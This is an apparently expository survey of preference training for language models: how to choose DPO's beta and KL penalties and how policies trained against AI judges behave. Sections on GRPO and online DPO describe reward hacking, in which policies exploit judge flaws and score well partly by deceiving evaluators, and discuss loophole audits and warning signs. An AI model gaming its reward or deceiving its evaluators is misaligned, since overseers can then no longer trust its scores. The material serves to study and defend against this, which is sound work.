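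| Model size | Best β and learning rate, Olmo 3 data | Best β and learning rate, UltraFeedback | Loss on UltraFeedback from using the Olmo 3 setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.01, 4 millionths | 0.01, 4 millionths | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.01, 4 millionths | 0.04, 4 millionths | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.01, 2 millionths | 0.04, 4 millionths | 0.67 |
| 8B | 0.01, 1 millionth | 0.04, 4 millionths | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.01, 1 millionth | 0.04, 4 millionths | 1.00 |

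For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. The learning rate changed along with β, so β accounts for only part of this reversal. All the best values of β were at the edge of the range, so the true optimum could be below 0.01 on one dataset and above 0.04 on the other. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with one seed.

A bad setting can cancel the benefit of DPO. When a judge compared chat answers from the 4B models trained on Olmo 3's data, the worst settings did worse than the model before DPO, and the best setting had an estimated 84.5% chance of beating the worst.

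### Why the best values differ

Olmo 3's pairs usually contain a clearly better answer, while UltraFeedback has many near-ties and some mislabeled pairs. This difference in label reliability could explain why a larger β worked better on UltraFeedback, but the runs also differed in length, with 2,031 steps on Olmo 3's data and 469 on UltraFeedback.

The number of steps and the learning rate matter because training usually ends before β has had its full effect. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that a pair stops influencing the policy once its push, βσ(−βm), falls below a tolerance τ. Shorter runs have a higher τ. Setting the push equal to τ and solving for the margin m gives

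$$m_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the push is too weak from the start, and the policy barely moves away from the reference model. The final margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks at higher values. With τ = 0.0006, roughly Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs, the peak is near β = 0.003. The margin is about 60% of its peak at β = 0.01 and about 11% at β = 0.1.

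The measured KL divergence followed this pattern. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with five seeds for each β. The divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, but the policy barely moved at 0.0005. A developer who lowers β to let the policy move further may therefore find that it moves less. These runs used plain gradient descent. Adam hides most of the effect, but Kruzhilov also found it with a variant of Adam when β was very small.

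The best setting also depends on what the developer measures. On Olmo 3's data, the 14B model did best on chat benchmarks with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. On the other benchmarks, which test abilities such as mathematics and common sense, it did best with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The DPO loss on held-out pairs is a poor way to compare settings. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the setting with the lowest held-out loss had a chat score that was, on average, more than halfway from the best to the worst. One reason, according to Kruzhilov, is that the loss depends only on β times the margin, so a small β with a large margin can give the same loss as a large β with a small margin. Two of Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, had nearly identical loss curves, but their KL divergences differed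 by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 14 points.

Some published values of β are for losses other than the standard DPO loss. The Olmo 3 recipe in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* lists β = 5.0, fifty times the usual default. In a loss that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens, 5.0 has the same effect on 200-token answers as 0.025 in the standard loss. Before copying a value, a developer should check whether the loss sums the log-ratios over tokens or averages them.

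### A narrow band in Mistral-7B

A coarse grid of β values can miss a narrow range in which a model behaves differently. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and lasted 200 steps, with four pairs per step. Pollanen scored the models on 14 short probe questions about logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. The scores compare log-probabilities per token, and a positive score means the model favors the correct behavior.

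Mistral's average logic score was positive only at β = 0.008 (+0.16), 0.010 (+0.04) and 0.012 (+0.15). It was slightly negative at 0.009 (−0.06) and 0.015 (−0.04), and about −0.4 at both ends of the range. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate by a factor of 20 at three values of β. Qwen's scores changed gradually, with no narrow band like Mistral's.

The band in Mistral may be partly due to chance. Near its edges, the logic score changed sign between random seeds. Over five seeds at β = 0.006, the score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest score in the band. Resistance to false claims varied even more. At β = 0.01, it was +1.25 in the main run but averaged −0.75 over five seeds in a separate test.

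The logic score also averages only three probes. At β = 0.01, one syllogism scored +2.38, another scored −0.62, and a question about ordering scored −1.62. The average was positive even though Mistral favored the wrong answer on two of the three probes.

In LLaMA-2, the correlation between the DPO margin and the logic score was −0.91 across the 13 values of β. A developer who kept the run with the largest margin would probably have kept one of the worst at logic. In Mistral the correlation was +0.27, so neither a large margin nor a small one was consistently associated with better logic scores across the two models.

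Pollanen also tested whether lowering β reverses the effects of training at a higher value. Mistral policies trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29 on logic over five seeds. Policies trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12 on logic, and their format score was also lower (−1.02 versus −0.76). Pollanen concludes that a higher β can do lasting damage. But the second group trained for twice as long, and no group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could also explain the difference.

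The study used 14 probes, 800 pairs per run and models from 2023 and early 2024, so it is weak evidence that a current model would have a special band of β near 0.01. It still gives good reason to run several seeds and to test abilities separately.

### A separate β for each pair

A single β treats a dangerous error and a slight difference in tone alike. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, instead set β for each pair before training. A teacher model rates the size of the difference between the two answers and its confidence that the preferred one is really better, both from 0 to 1. The pair then gets

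$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

A serious factual error rated 0.8 for size and 0.9 for confidence gets a β of 0.22, while a difference in style rated 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.07. The default version combines ratings from three teachers, each using three prompts. This takes nine calls per pair, or about 540,000 for the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs in the experiments.

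He et al. use a larger β to give important pairs more weight, but this works only early in training. Once two pairs both have margins above about 10, the one with β = 0.03 produces a larger gradient than the one with β = 0.3.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For ordinary DPO, He and colleagues tried β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and reported the best result. The random version draws a β between 0.03 and 0.3 for each pair.

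| Policy | DPO, best single β | Random β per pair | SP2DPO, default | SP2DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.57% | not run | not run | 31.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The default version beat random values on all three models where He and colleagues ran it, so the teachers' ratings carried some information, but it trailed ordinary DPO on all three. The best version beat ordinary DPO on two of four models, but the researchers chose it from at least nine versions by its score on the same test. They tried only three values of β for ordinary DPO, none below 0.1. For now, a small sweep over values of a single β looks like a better use of the budget than half a million annotation calls.

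β-DPO, a method from 2024, adjusts β during training according to the quality of the data and the difficulty of the examples. Such a method can respond to the policy's progress, which a schedule fixed in advance can't do. A fixed schedule has the advantage that the developer can inspect it before training.

### Previewing other values without retraining

Each value of β normally requires a separate training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to approximate other values with one trained policy and its reference model. The best policy for a given β multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that factor to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the factor for a coefficient of β/λ. Therefore

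$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

In the earlier example with one good and one bad answer, the best policy at β = 1 gives the good answer 73% of the time. Setting λ to 0.5 lowers this to 62%, which matches the best policy at β = 2. Setting λ to 2 raises it to 88%, as training at β = 0.5 would.

For real text, the formula would require a sum over every possible answer, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. Both models compute their logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, and the next token comes from

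$$\text{softmax}\big(\lambda\, z_{\beta} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where z_β and z_ref are the logits of the trained policy and the reference model. With λ = 0 this is the reference model, and with λ = 1 it is the trained policy. Running both models doubles the time and memory that each answer takes.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on a summarization policy they had trained by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to β from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained the policy at those β values for comparison. A PaLM 2 judge compared summaries of 1,000 posts, and the approximated policies had win rates similar to those of the retrained ones. Both methods showed that a β below 0.1 would have been better.

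They also applied the method to Zephyr-7B, a DPO model, where λ clearly changed the answers but λ = 10 produced broken text. DPO previews generally deserve more caution because the formula assumes that the policy has reached the optimum for its β. DPO on hard labels has no finite optimum, so the policy depends on when training stops. A preview can narrow the range of β, but the developer should retrain at the chosen value.

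### A procedure for choosing β

Trying β values that are each about three times the last, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, covers a wide range with few runs. Every run should use the same preference pairs, batch size, number of steps and learning rate, so that only β differs.

The developer can save compute by checking the runs partway through. Mahadik and colleagues compared rankings at about 30% of training with the final rankings, and the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 across the five model sizes on Olmo 3's data. For the 4B model, the setting that led at the early check also finished best, while the best setting for the 1.7B model was the worst for the 4B one. An early check on the actual policy is therefore more useful than a full sweep on a smaller model, but the developer should use it to drop only the settings that are clearly behind.

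The remaining values need at least three seeds each. For every finished policy, the developer records the win rate against the reference model, the KL divergence on new prompts, the average answer length, and scores on tests of abilities that the preference data does not target. The table uses invented figures to show what the results might look like.

| β | Win rate, with range over three seeds | KL divergence per answer | Average length in tokens | Mathematics test |
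|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0 | 245 | 62% |
| 0.003 | 61% (52–67%) | 95 | 430 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 68% (66–70%) | 48 | 355 | 58% |
| 0.03 | 67% (65–68%) | 24 | 290 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 62% (61–63%) | 9 | 262 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 55% (54–57%) | 3 | 251 | 62% |

A β of 0.01 has the highest win rate, but its lead over 0.03 is smaller than the variation between seeds. The policy at 0.01 has also moved twice as far from the reference model and lost four points in mathematics. Its answers are 45% longer than the reference model's, and some of its wins may come from length alone. A developer with these results should choose 0.03. If the best value had been at either end of the grid, 0.003 or 0.3, the developer would next have extended the grid.

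*Pre-DPO* (2025) tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0 at a fixed learning rate, then tried four learning rates with the two best values of β. This takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss a β that works well only at a different learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching both together, which is worth the extra runs if the best β changes with the learning rate.

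A new judge requires a new sweep of β, because a sharper judge acts like a smaller β. Changing the rubric or switching between soft and hard labels also requires a new sweep. With soft labels, the developer can center the new grid on the old β, rescaled by the ratio of the two judges' log-odds. With hard labels, this conversion isn't available, but the old β and its neighbors on the grid are reasonable starting points.

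## Training against a judge: which judge, and how large a KL penalty

When a policy trains on stored pairs, only the judge's mistakes on those pairs can affect it. In GRPO and online DPO, the judge scores answers that the policy has just written, so training can expose and reinforce new mistakes as the answers change. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common, and the judge then rewards it more often.

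Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers has a flaw that the judge rewards, so that these answers score 1 and all others score 0.5. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain about two of the flawed answers, too few to have much effect. But the policy that maximizes this reward minus the KL penalty produces them 1.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 69% at β = 0.05.

### How gold reward rises and falls

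In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move from its starting point before optimizing against a reward model does more harm than good. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model, using PPO without a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell.

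With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fits the gold reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the runs, and neither is the β of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where it equals b times d. Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so the peak is higher and comes at a larger d. For example, if a is 1 and b falls from 0.40 to 0.35, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 41, and its height rises from 1.8 to 2.2.

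The fall in quality suggests that the judge's errors have some structure, such as growing larger as answers become less like those the reward model learned from. Simple random errors would not cause it. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score would still bring half a point of quality on average, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall.

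A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, so the limit seems to depend more on the reward model than on the policy. It also depends on the training method. Picking the best of 1,000 answers by score corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.9, but reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same gain. A developer therefore can't copy a safe KL divergence from a run that used a different method.

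The same curve describes DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward and found that the curve's formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent the decline in win rate.

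Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold reward, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers often take the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its training data can support. The paper treats data and divergence as separate budgets.

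### Judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, repeated this kind of experiment in March 2026 with language models as judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length and scored each answer from 0 to 9. Its scores on about 164,000 examples were used to train Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these learned to give a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO to match its scores.

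The researchers used these judges to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. The gold judge then scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached that judge's top score of 9 while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, as in the 2022 experiments, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall. Gold scores kept rising with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7B reasoning judge gave a higher peak than its non-reasoning counterpart, followed by a milder decline.

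The policies trained against reasoning judges scored well partly by deceiving the evaluators, including the gold judge, so their gold scores are poor evidence that their answers were good. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably shares some of its blind spots, and a policy that exploits one of these will score well with both.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set (100 is perfect, 0 is chance level) and how the policies' gold scores changed.

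| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below those with long reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
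| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on the test set did not predict whether policies trained against it would fail. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, yet its policies' gold scores still fell. The 4B judge with long reasoning did no better on the test set than the 8B judge that had learned to reason without imitation, but the policies trained against them had opposite outcomes. A fixed test set contains ordinary answers, which a policy soon stops writing during training.

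Fine-tuning the judge also mattered. When the researchers used the original Qwen3 4B as a reasoning judge, the scores it gave rose quickly but the gold scores improved very little.

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute. The 8B judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, or nearly 8,000 for a group of eight answers, and hosting the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policy. Reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed in the same way when they compared answers in pairs, but training took about six times as long as when they scored each answer separately.

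### High win rates from a weak judge

Online DPO also lets the policy exploit its judge, even though each verdict only picks a winner. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports training policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with several judges. The weakest was a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small, older language model. The others included Skywork (a strong reward model of 8 billion parameters), Beaver (a reward model for safety) and three versions of GPT-5. The researchers used each policy's training judge to measure that policy's win rate against its starting point, and used average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks as an independent check.

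On the harmlessness data, policies trained with the weak judge often had win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen3 1.7B reached win rates of only 50% to 60%. These win rates aren't comparable because they are based on different judges' preferences, but a developer who looked only at win rates would have preferred the policies that lost accuracy.

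The damage also varied widely between random seeds. For Gemma 2B with the weak judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so some runs collapsed while others lost little. With the safety judge, the average loss was 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. One successful pilot run is therefore weak evidence that the next run with the same settings will succeed.

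Oh and colleagues also tested a method that selects uncertain prompts and pairs of answers with a large margin between them. It nearly eliminated the accuracy loss for Gemma 2B with both judges, but the stronger starting models benefited less, and win rates did not rise consistently. Each cycle of labeling and updating also took about 20 times as long, so changing the judge is probably a faster remedy.

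### Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

In the reasoning-judge study, a larger KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. Yixin Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against the 14B non-reasoning judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the gold scores showed similar hacking at every value. They write that the policy still reached high scores from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01. A larger penalty should make that harder, so "larger" is probably a slip for "smaller".

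Gao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with PPO. In their runs, the KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, much as stopping early would limit it, but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to other training settings.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a case where the KL penalty made a large difference. They trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics with a variant of GRPO. A program checked the answers in some runs, while in others the judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, saw the correct answer and scored the policy's answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy solved. Gradient regularization, the researchers' own method,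 replaces the KL penalty.

| Source of the reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The 1.5B policy solved more than half of the problems with a KL penalty, but almost none without one, even as it learned to satisfy the judge. The penalty improved the 0.5B policy by only 3.5 points, which is within the variation between seeds. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered that policy's score by 8 points. A KL penalty makes more sense when the reward is easy to exploit than when it is reliable.

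The penalty also helped on general instructions. The same team trained reward models on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences and used them to train three policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of chat prompts. Compared with no penalty, a tuned β raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion.

An older experiment suggests that the right KL penalty depends on the strength of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al.) trained a 13B policy with PPO against reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the penalty coefficient β decreased. The larger one worked with a smaller penalty, so the paper used β = 0.0325 for it and 0.05 for the smaller one. This fits the 2022 finding that gold reward peaks later with a larger reward model.

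The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| Experiment | Task | Source of the reward | Length of run | β tried | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yixin Liu and colleagues | General instructions | 14B judge, no reasoning | Up to 1,200 steps | 0 to 0.1 | Hacking at every value |
| Ackermann and colleagues, mathematics | Grade-school problems | 1.5B judge that sees the correct answer | About an hour and a half | 0 and 0.05 | Prevented the larger policy's collapse |
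| Ackermann and colleagues, chat | General instructions | Reward model | At most 500 or 1,000 steps | 0, and 0.03 to 0.15 | Win rate rose by 4 to 9 points |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | General instructions | 13B or 70B reward model | About 950 steps | 0.01 to 0.05 | The weaker reward model needed a larger β |

Real improvement was easier on the mathematics task because the larger policy could already solve more than a third of the problems, so it could earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Open-ended instructions have no comparable set of correct answers that the policy can already produce, and once it has made the easy improvements, exploiting the judge may be the main way left to raise its score.

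The mathematics result is partly due to when training stopped. Without a penalty, test accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the table reports the policy after the fall. A developer who had stopped at the peak might not have needed a penalty. But the chat experiment used early stopping in every condition, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. Some of that gain may have come from the researchers tuning β, but its size suggests that a penalty can sometimes help in ways that early stopping does not.

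The versions of GRPO also differ. In the reasoning-judge study, GRPO divided each reward r by its group's standard deviation s. Maximizing r/s minus β times the KL divergence is the same as maximizing r minus βs times the divergence. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, then β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.02 on the judge's original scale. As the policy learns to get nearly the same high score every time, s shrinks and the penalty weakens. Ackermann and colleagues used a version without this division, so their penalty did not weaken in this way. No experiment isolates this difference, but a β of 0.1 in one study may be a weaker penalty than a β of 0.05 in the other.

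### Why a penalty limits the damage without repairing the judge

A KL penalty leaves the judge's scores unchanged. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it merely restricts how hard the policy can optimize the same flawed objective, and that it can hold back real improvements too. They also give a bound that shows what the restriction achieves. Let u(y) be the size of the judge's error on answer y. For any positive number λ,

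$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda u}\big]\Big)$$

The left side is the judge's average error on the policy's answers. The KL penalty controls the first term on the right. The second term depends on the judge's errors on the reference model's answers, and only a better judge can reduce it.

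A rare flaw can become common even at a modest KL divergence. In the example at the start of this section, the reference model gives the flawed answer once in 10,000 attempts. A policy can give it 10% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.6, half the time at 3.9, and every time at 9.2. Useful training often moves a policy further than that. In one of Kruzhilov's DPO runs, the divergence was 0.54 per token, or more than 100 for a 200-token answer. A penalty strong enough to rule out every rare flaw would therefore also prevent most of the learning. In practice, the penalty works by making the net gain from the flaw smaller than the net gain from other changes that raise the score.

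Wang and colleagues change the reward instead. They assume that the judge's scores for the possible answers to a prompt may be wrong by up to δ in total. For any corrected set of scores, a policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls below the best policy's. They choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. When the developer trusts the judge less and sets a larger δ, the policy spreads its answers more evenly. For example, if the judge scores two answers 1.0 and 0.8, the policy always gives the first answer when δ = 0.1, but gives it 75% of the time when δ = 0.4 and 60% when δ = 1.

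For a real language model, the method approximates this by adding a bonus to the rewards in GRPO, and it increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference model. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A method that optimized for the worst-case reward instead of the worst-case regret reached 0.79. These are peak values, so a developer without a gold judge would still have to decide when to stop training.

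### Gradient regularization and moving the reference model

Gradient regularization starts from the idea that a judge's errors often form narrow peaks. True quality rarely changes much between two nearly identical answers, so if a tiny change in the policy makes the score jump, the judge is probably wrong. With J as the average reward and γ as a coefficient that the developer chooses, the policy maximizes

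$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

The second term penalizes policies where the reward changes steeply. To estimate its effect, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction makes the reward change less steeply. In one setup, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

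In the table above, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four rows. On the chat prompts, it raised the 3B policy's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the penalty. With gradient regularization, a 0.5B policy also reached about the same accuracy using the 1.5B judge as it did using a better 4B judge without regularization.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous, normally distributed actions, but a language model's actions are words. The largest policy in these tests had 3 billion parameters. If a judge consistently overrates a broad class of answers, such as long ones, the reward has no narrow peak there, and the method may even favor those answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it.

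They also tested a simpler change, which replaces the reference model with the current policy every few hundred steps. Repeating the KL-penalized objective k times from a moving reference gives

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

In theory, then, k rounds with the penalty β lead to the same policy as one long round with β/k, but in summarization experiments they did not. Moving the reference raised the win rate of a 1B Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched it. Lowering β on a schedule helped, but not as much. For a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy, moving the reference made no real difference; the win rates were 82.0% and 82.5%. How training reaches the final penalty strength can evidently matter, as well as the strength itself.

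### Auditing the judge before training

Developers can test a judge on known kinds of flawed answers before a run, but a high acceptance rate does not mean that the policy will find the flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict that the policy will first exploit the flaw with the highest exposure, which is the judge's acceptance rate multiplied by the share of the starting policy's answers that have the flaw. With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step, while one that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 95% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times.

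To test the prediction, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with GRPO against seven judges on mathematics problems. The judges compared each of the model's answers with a reference answer, while a hidden program recorded whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers tracked 14 known types of flawed answer. The policy produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they planted each type in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of an earlier fine-tuning dataset. Each run lasted 300 steps and had no KL penalty.

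Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first type to spread had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of them, and the highest initial frequency in the policy's output in only 2.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four runs, a rule blocked one type of flawed answer, and they correctly predicted which type the model would exploit in three. In the other six, they planted only two types, chosen so that either the acceptance rate or the starting frequency pointed to a different type than exposure did. Exposure predicted the correct type in all six, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps, starting earlier when exposure was higher.

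A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict its safety. Of two related judges, the one with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 0.933 was exploited in only one. Size did not reliably predict safety either. A specialized verifier with 0.5 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 types on at most 0.4% of problems, while a general model with 35 billion parameters accepted one type on 85% of problems.

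All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When a judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A flawed answer that the judge accepts therefore moves the policy much further when few other answers are accepted. Mixing in problems that the policy can already sometimes solve should reduce this risk, although the hard and easy problems here also came from partly different sources.

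The audit predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second type of exploit later became dominant because the judge accepted it more often than the first. In the two runs that tested a rule blocking the first type, the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before another type spread. A developer who patches the judge should therefore repeat the audit with the current policy.

It took 4,000 sampled answers per set of problems to measure how often the policy produces each type of flawed answer. If a type never appears in 4,000 answers, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to about 0.2 rewards per step in runs of this size. No type with a starting exposure below 1.9 rewards per step spread in the main runs, but longer runs and larger batches give rare types more chances to spread. The audit covers only flaws that someone already knows about,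 and the evidence comes from one small policy that mostly had to learn the flaws first. For open-ended chat, a developer would have to collect flawed answers from pilot runs, and nobody has shown that the predictions hold there.

### Choices and warning signs for a run

The first choice is how much of the reward should come from the judge. If a program can check part of the task, it should supply the reward for that part. In the mathematics experiment, the best policy trained with a judge solved 67.8% of the problems, while a policy of the same size trained with a program and no regularization solved 72.9%.

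A fine-tuned judge that reasons is a good candidate if the budget allows for long verdicts. A small judge that is less prone to the known flaws may be safer than a large one. The unrelated model held out for evaluation should not have supplied the labels used to fine-tune the training judge, because the two would then be likely to share errors.

To choose β for GRPO, the developer can train pilot policies at 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, with at least two seeds each, and plot the evaluator's score against KL divergence instead of training steps. If the curves for different values of β coincide, the penalty is only slowing the policy down, and the developer can drop it, avoid running the reference model, and stop training near the peak score. If the curves with a penalty reach a higher score, the penalty is worth keeping. A smaller β is worth trying after a switch to a stronger judge, as with the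 70B reward model.

Different abilities peak at different times, so the developer needs frequent checkpoints and several tests. When Ivison and colleagues continued a PPO run for three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but precise instruction-following peaked after half a pass and mathematics after one. Lowering β also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score while mathematics declined. Their reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, which probably explains why the benchmark's GPT-4 judge gave higher scores.

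The table lists signs that a policy may have begun to exploit its judge.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while the evaluator's falls | Gao and colleagues; Yixin Liu and colleagues | Return to the checkpoint before the scores diverged |
| Win rate rises while benchmark accuracy drops | Oh and colleagues | Try a stronger judge before changing β |
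| The size of the gradient jumps after a stable period | Ackermann and colleagues | Read recent answers before continuing |
| The evaluator's score suddenly climbs much faster | Yixin Liu and colleagues | Have people check the answers |
| One unusual type of answer becomes more common | Lyu and colleagues | Block it and repeat the audit |

None of these signs is conclusive. The gradient can jump for harmless reasons, such as a change of reference model, and a sudden improvement may be real. People should therefore read a random sample of answers from every checkpoint the developer might release, including the highest-scoring checkpoints.

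## Biases that pass from the judge to the trained model

A policy can pick up its judge's biases without any reward hacking. If the judge slightly prefers long answers, tidy lists or a certain political tone, that preference affects thousands of labels, and training treats it like any other sign of quality.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose two answers are equally good and one is longer. A judge that makes only random errors picks the longer one 50% of the time, while a judge with a length bias might pick it 60% of the time. With 100 such pairs, the two judges are hard to tell apart because the observed share has a standard error of about five percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is half a point. As the number of pairs grows, random errors average out and give the policy no reason to change the length of its answers, but a length bias remains and the policy learns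 it more reliably.

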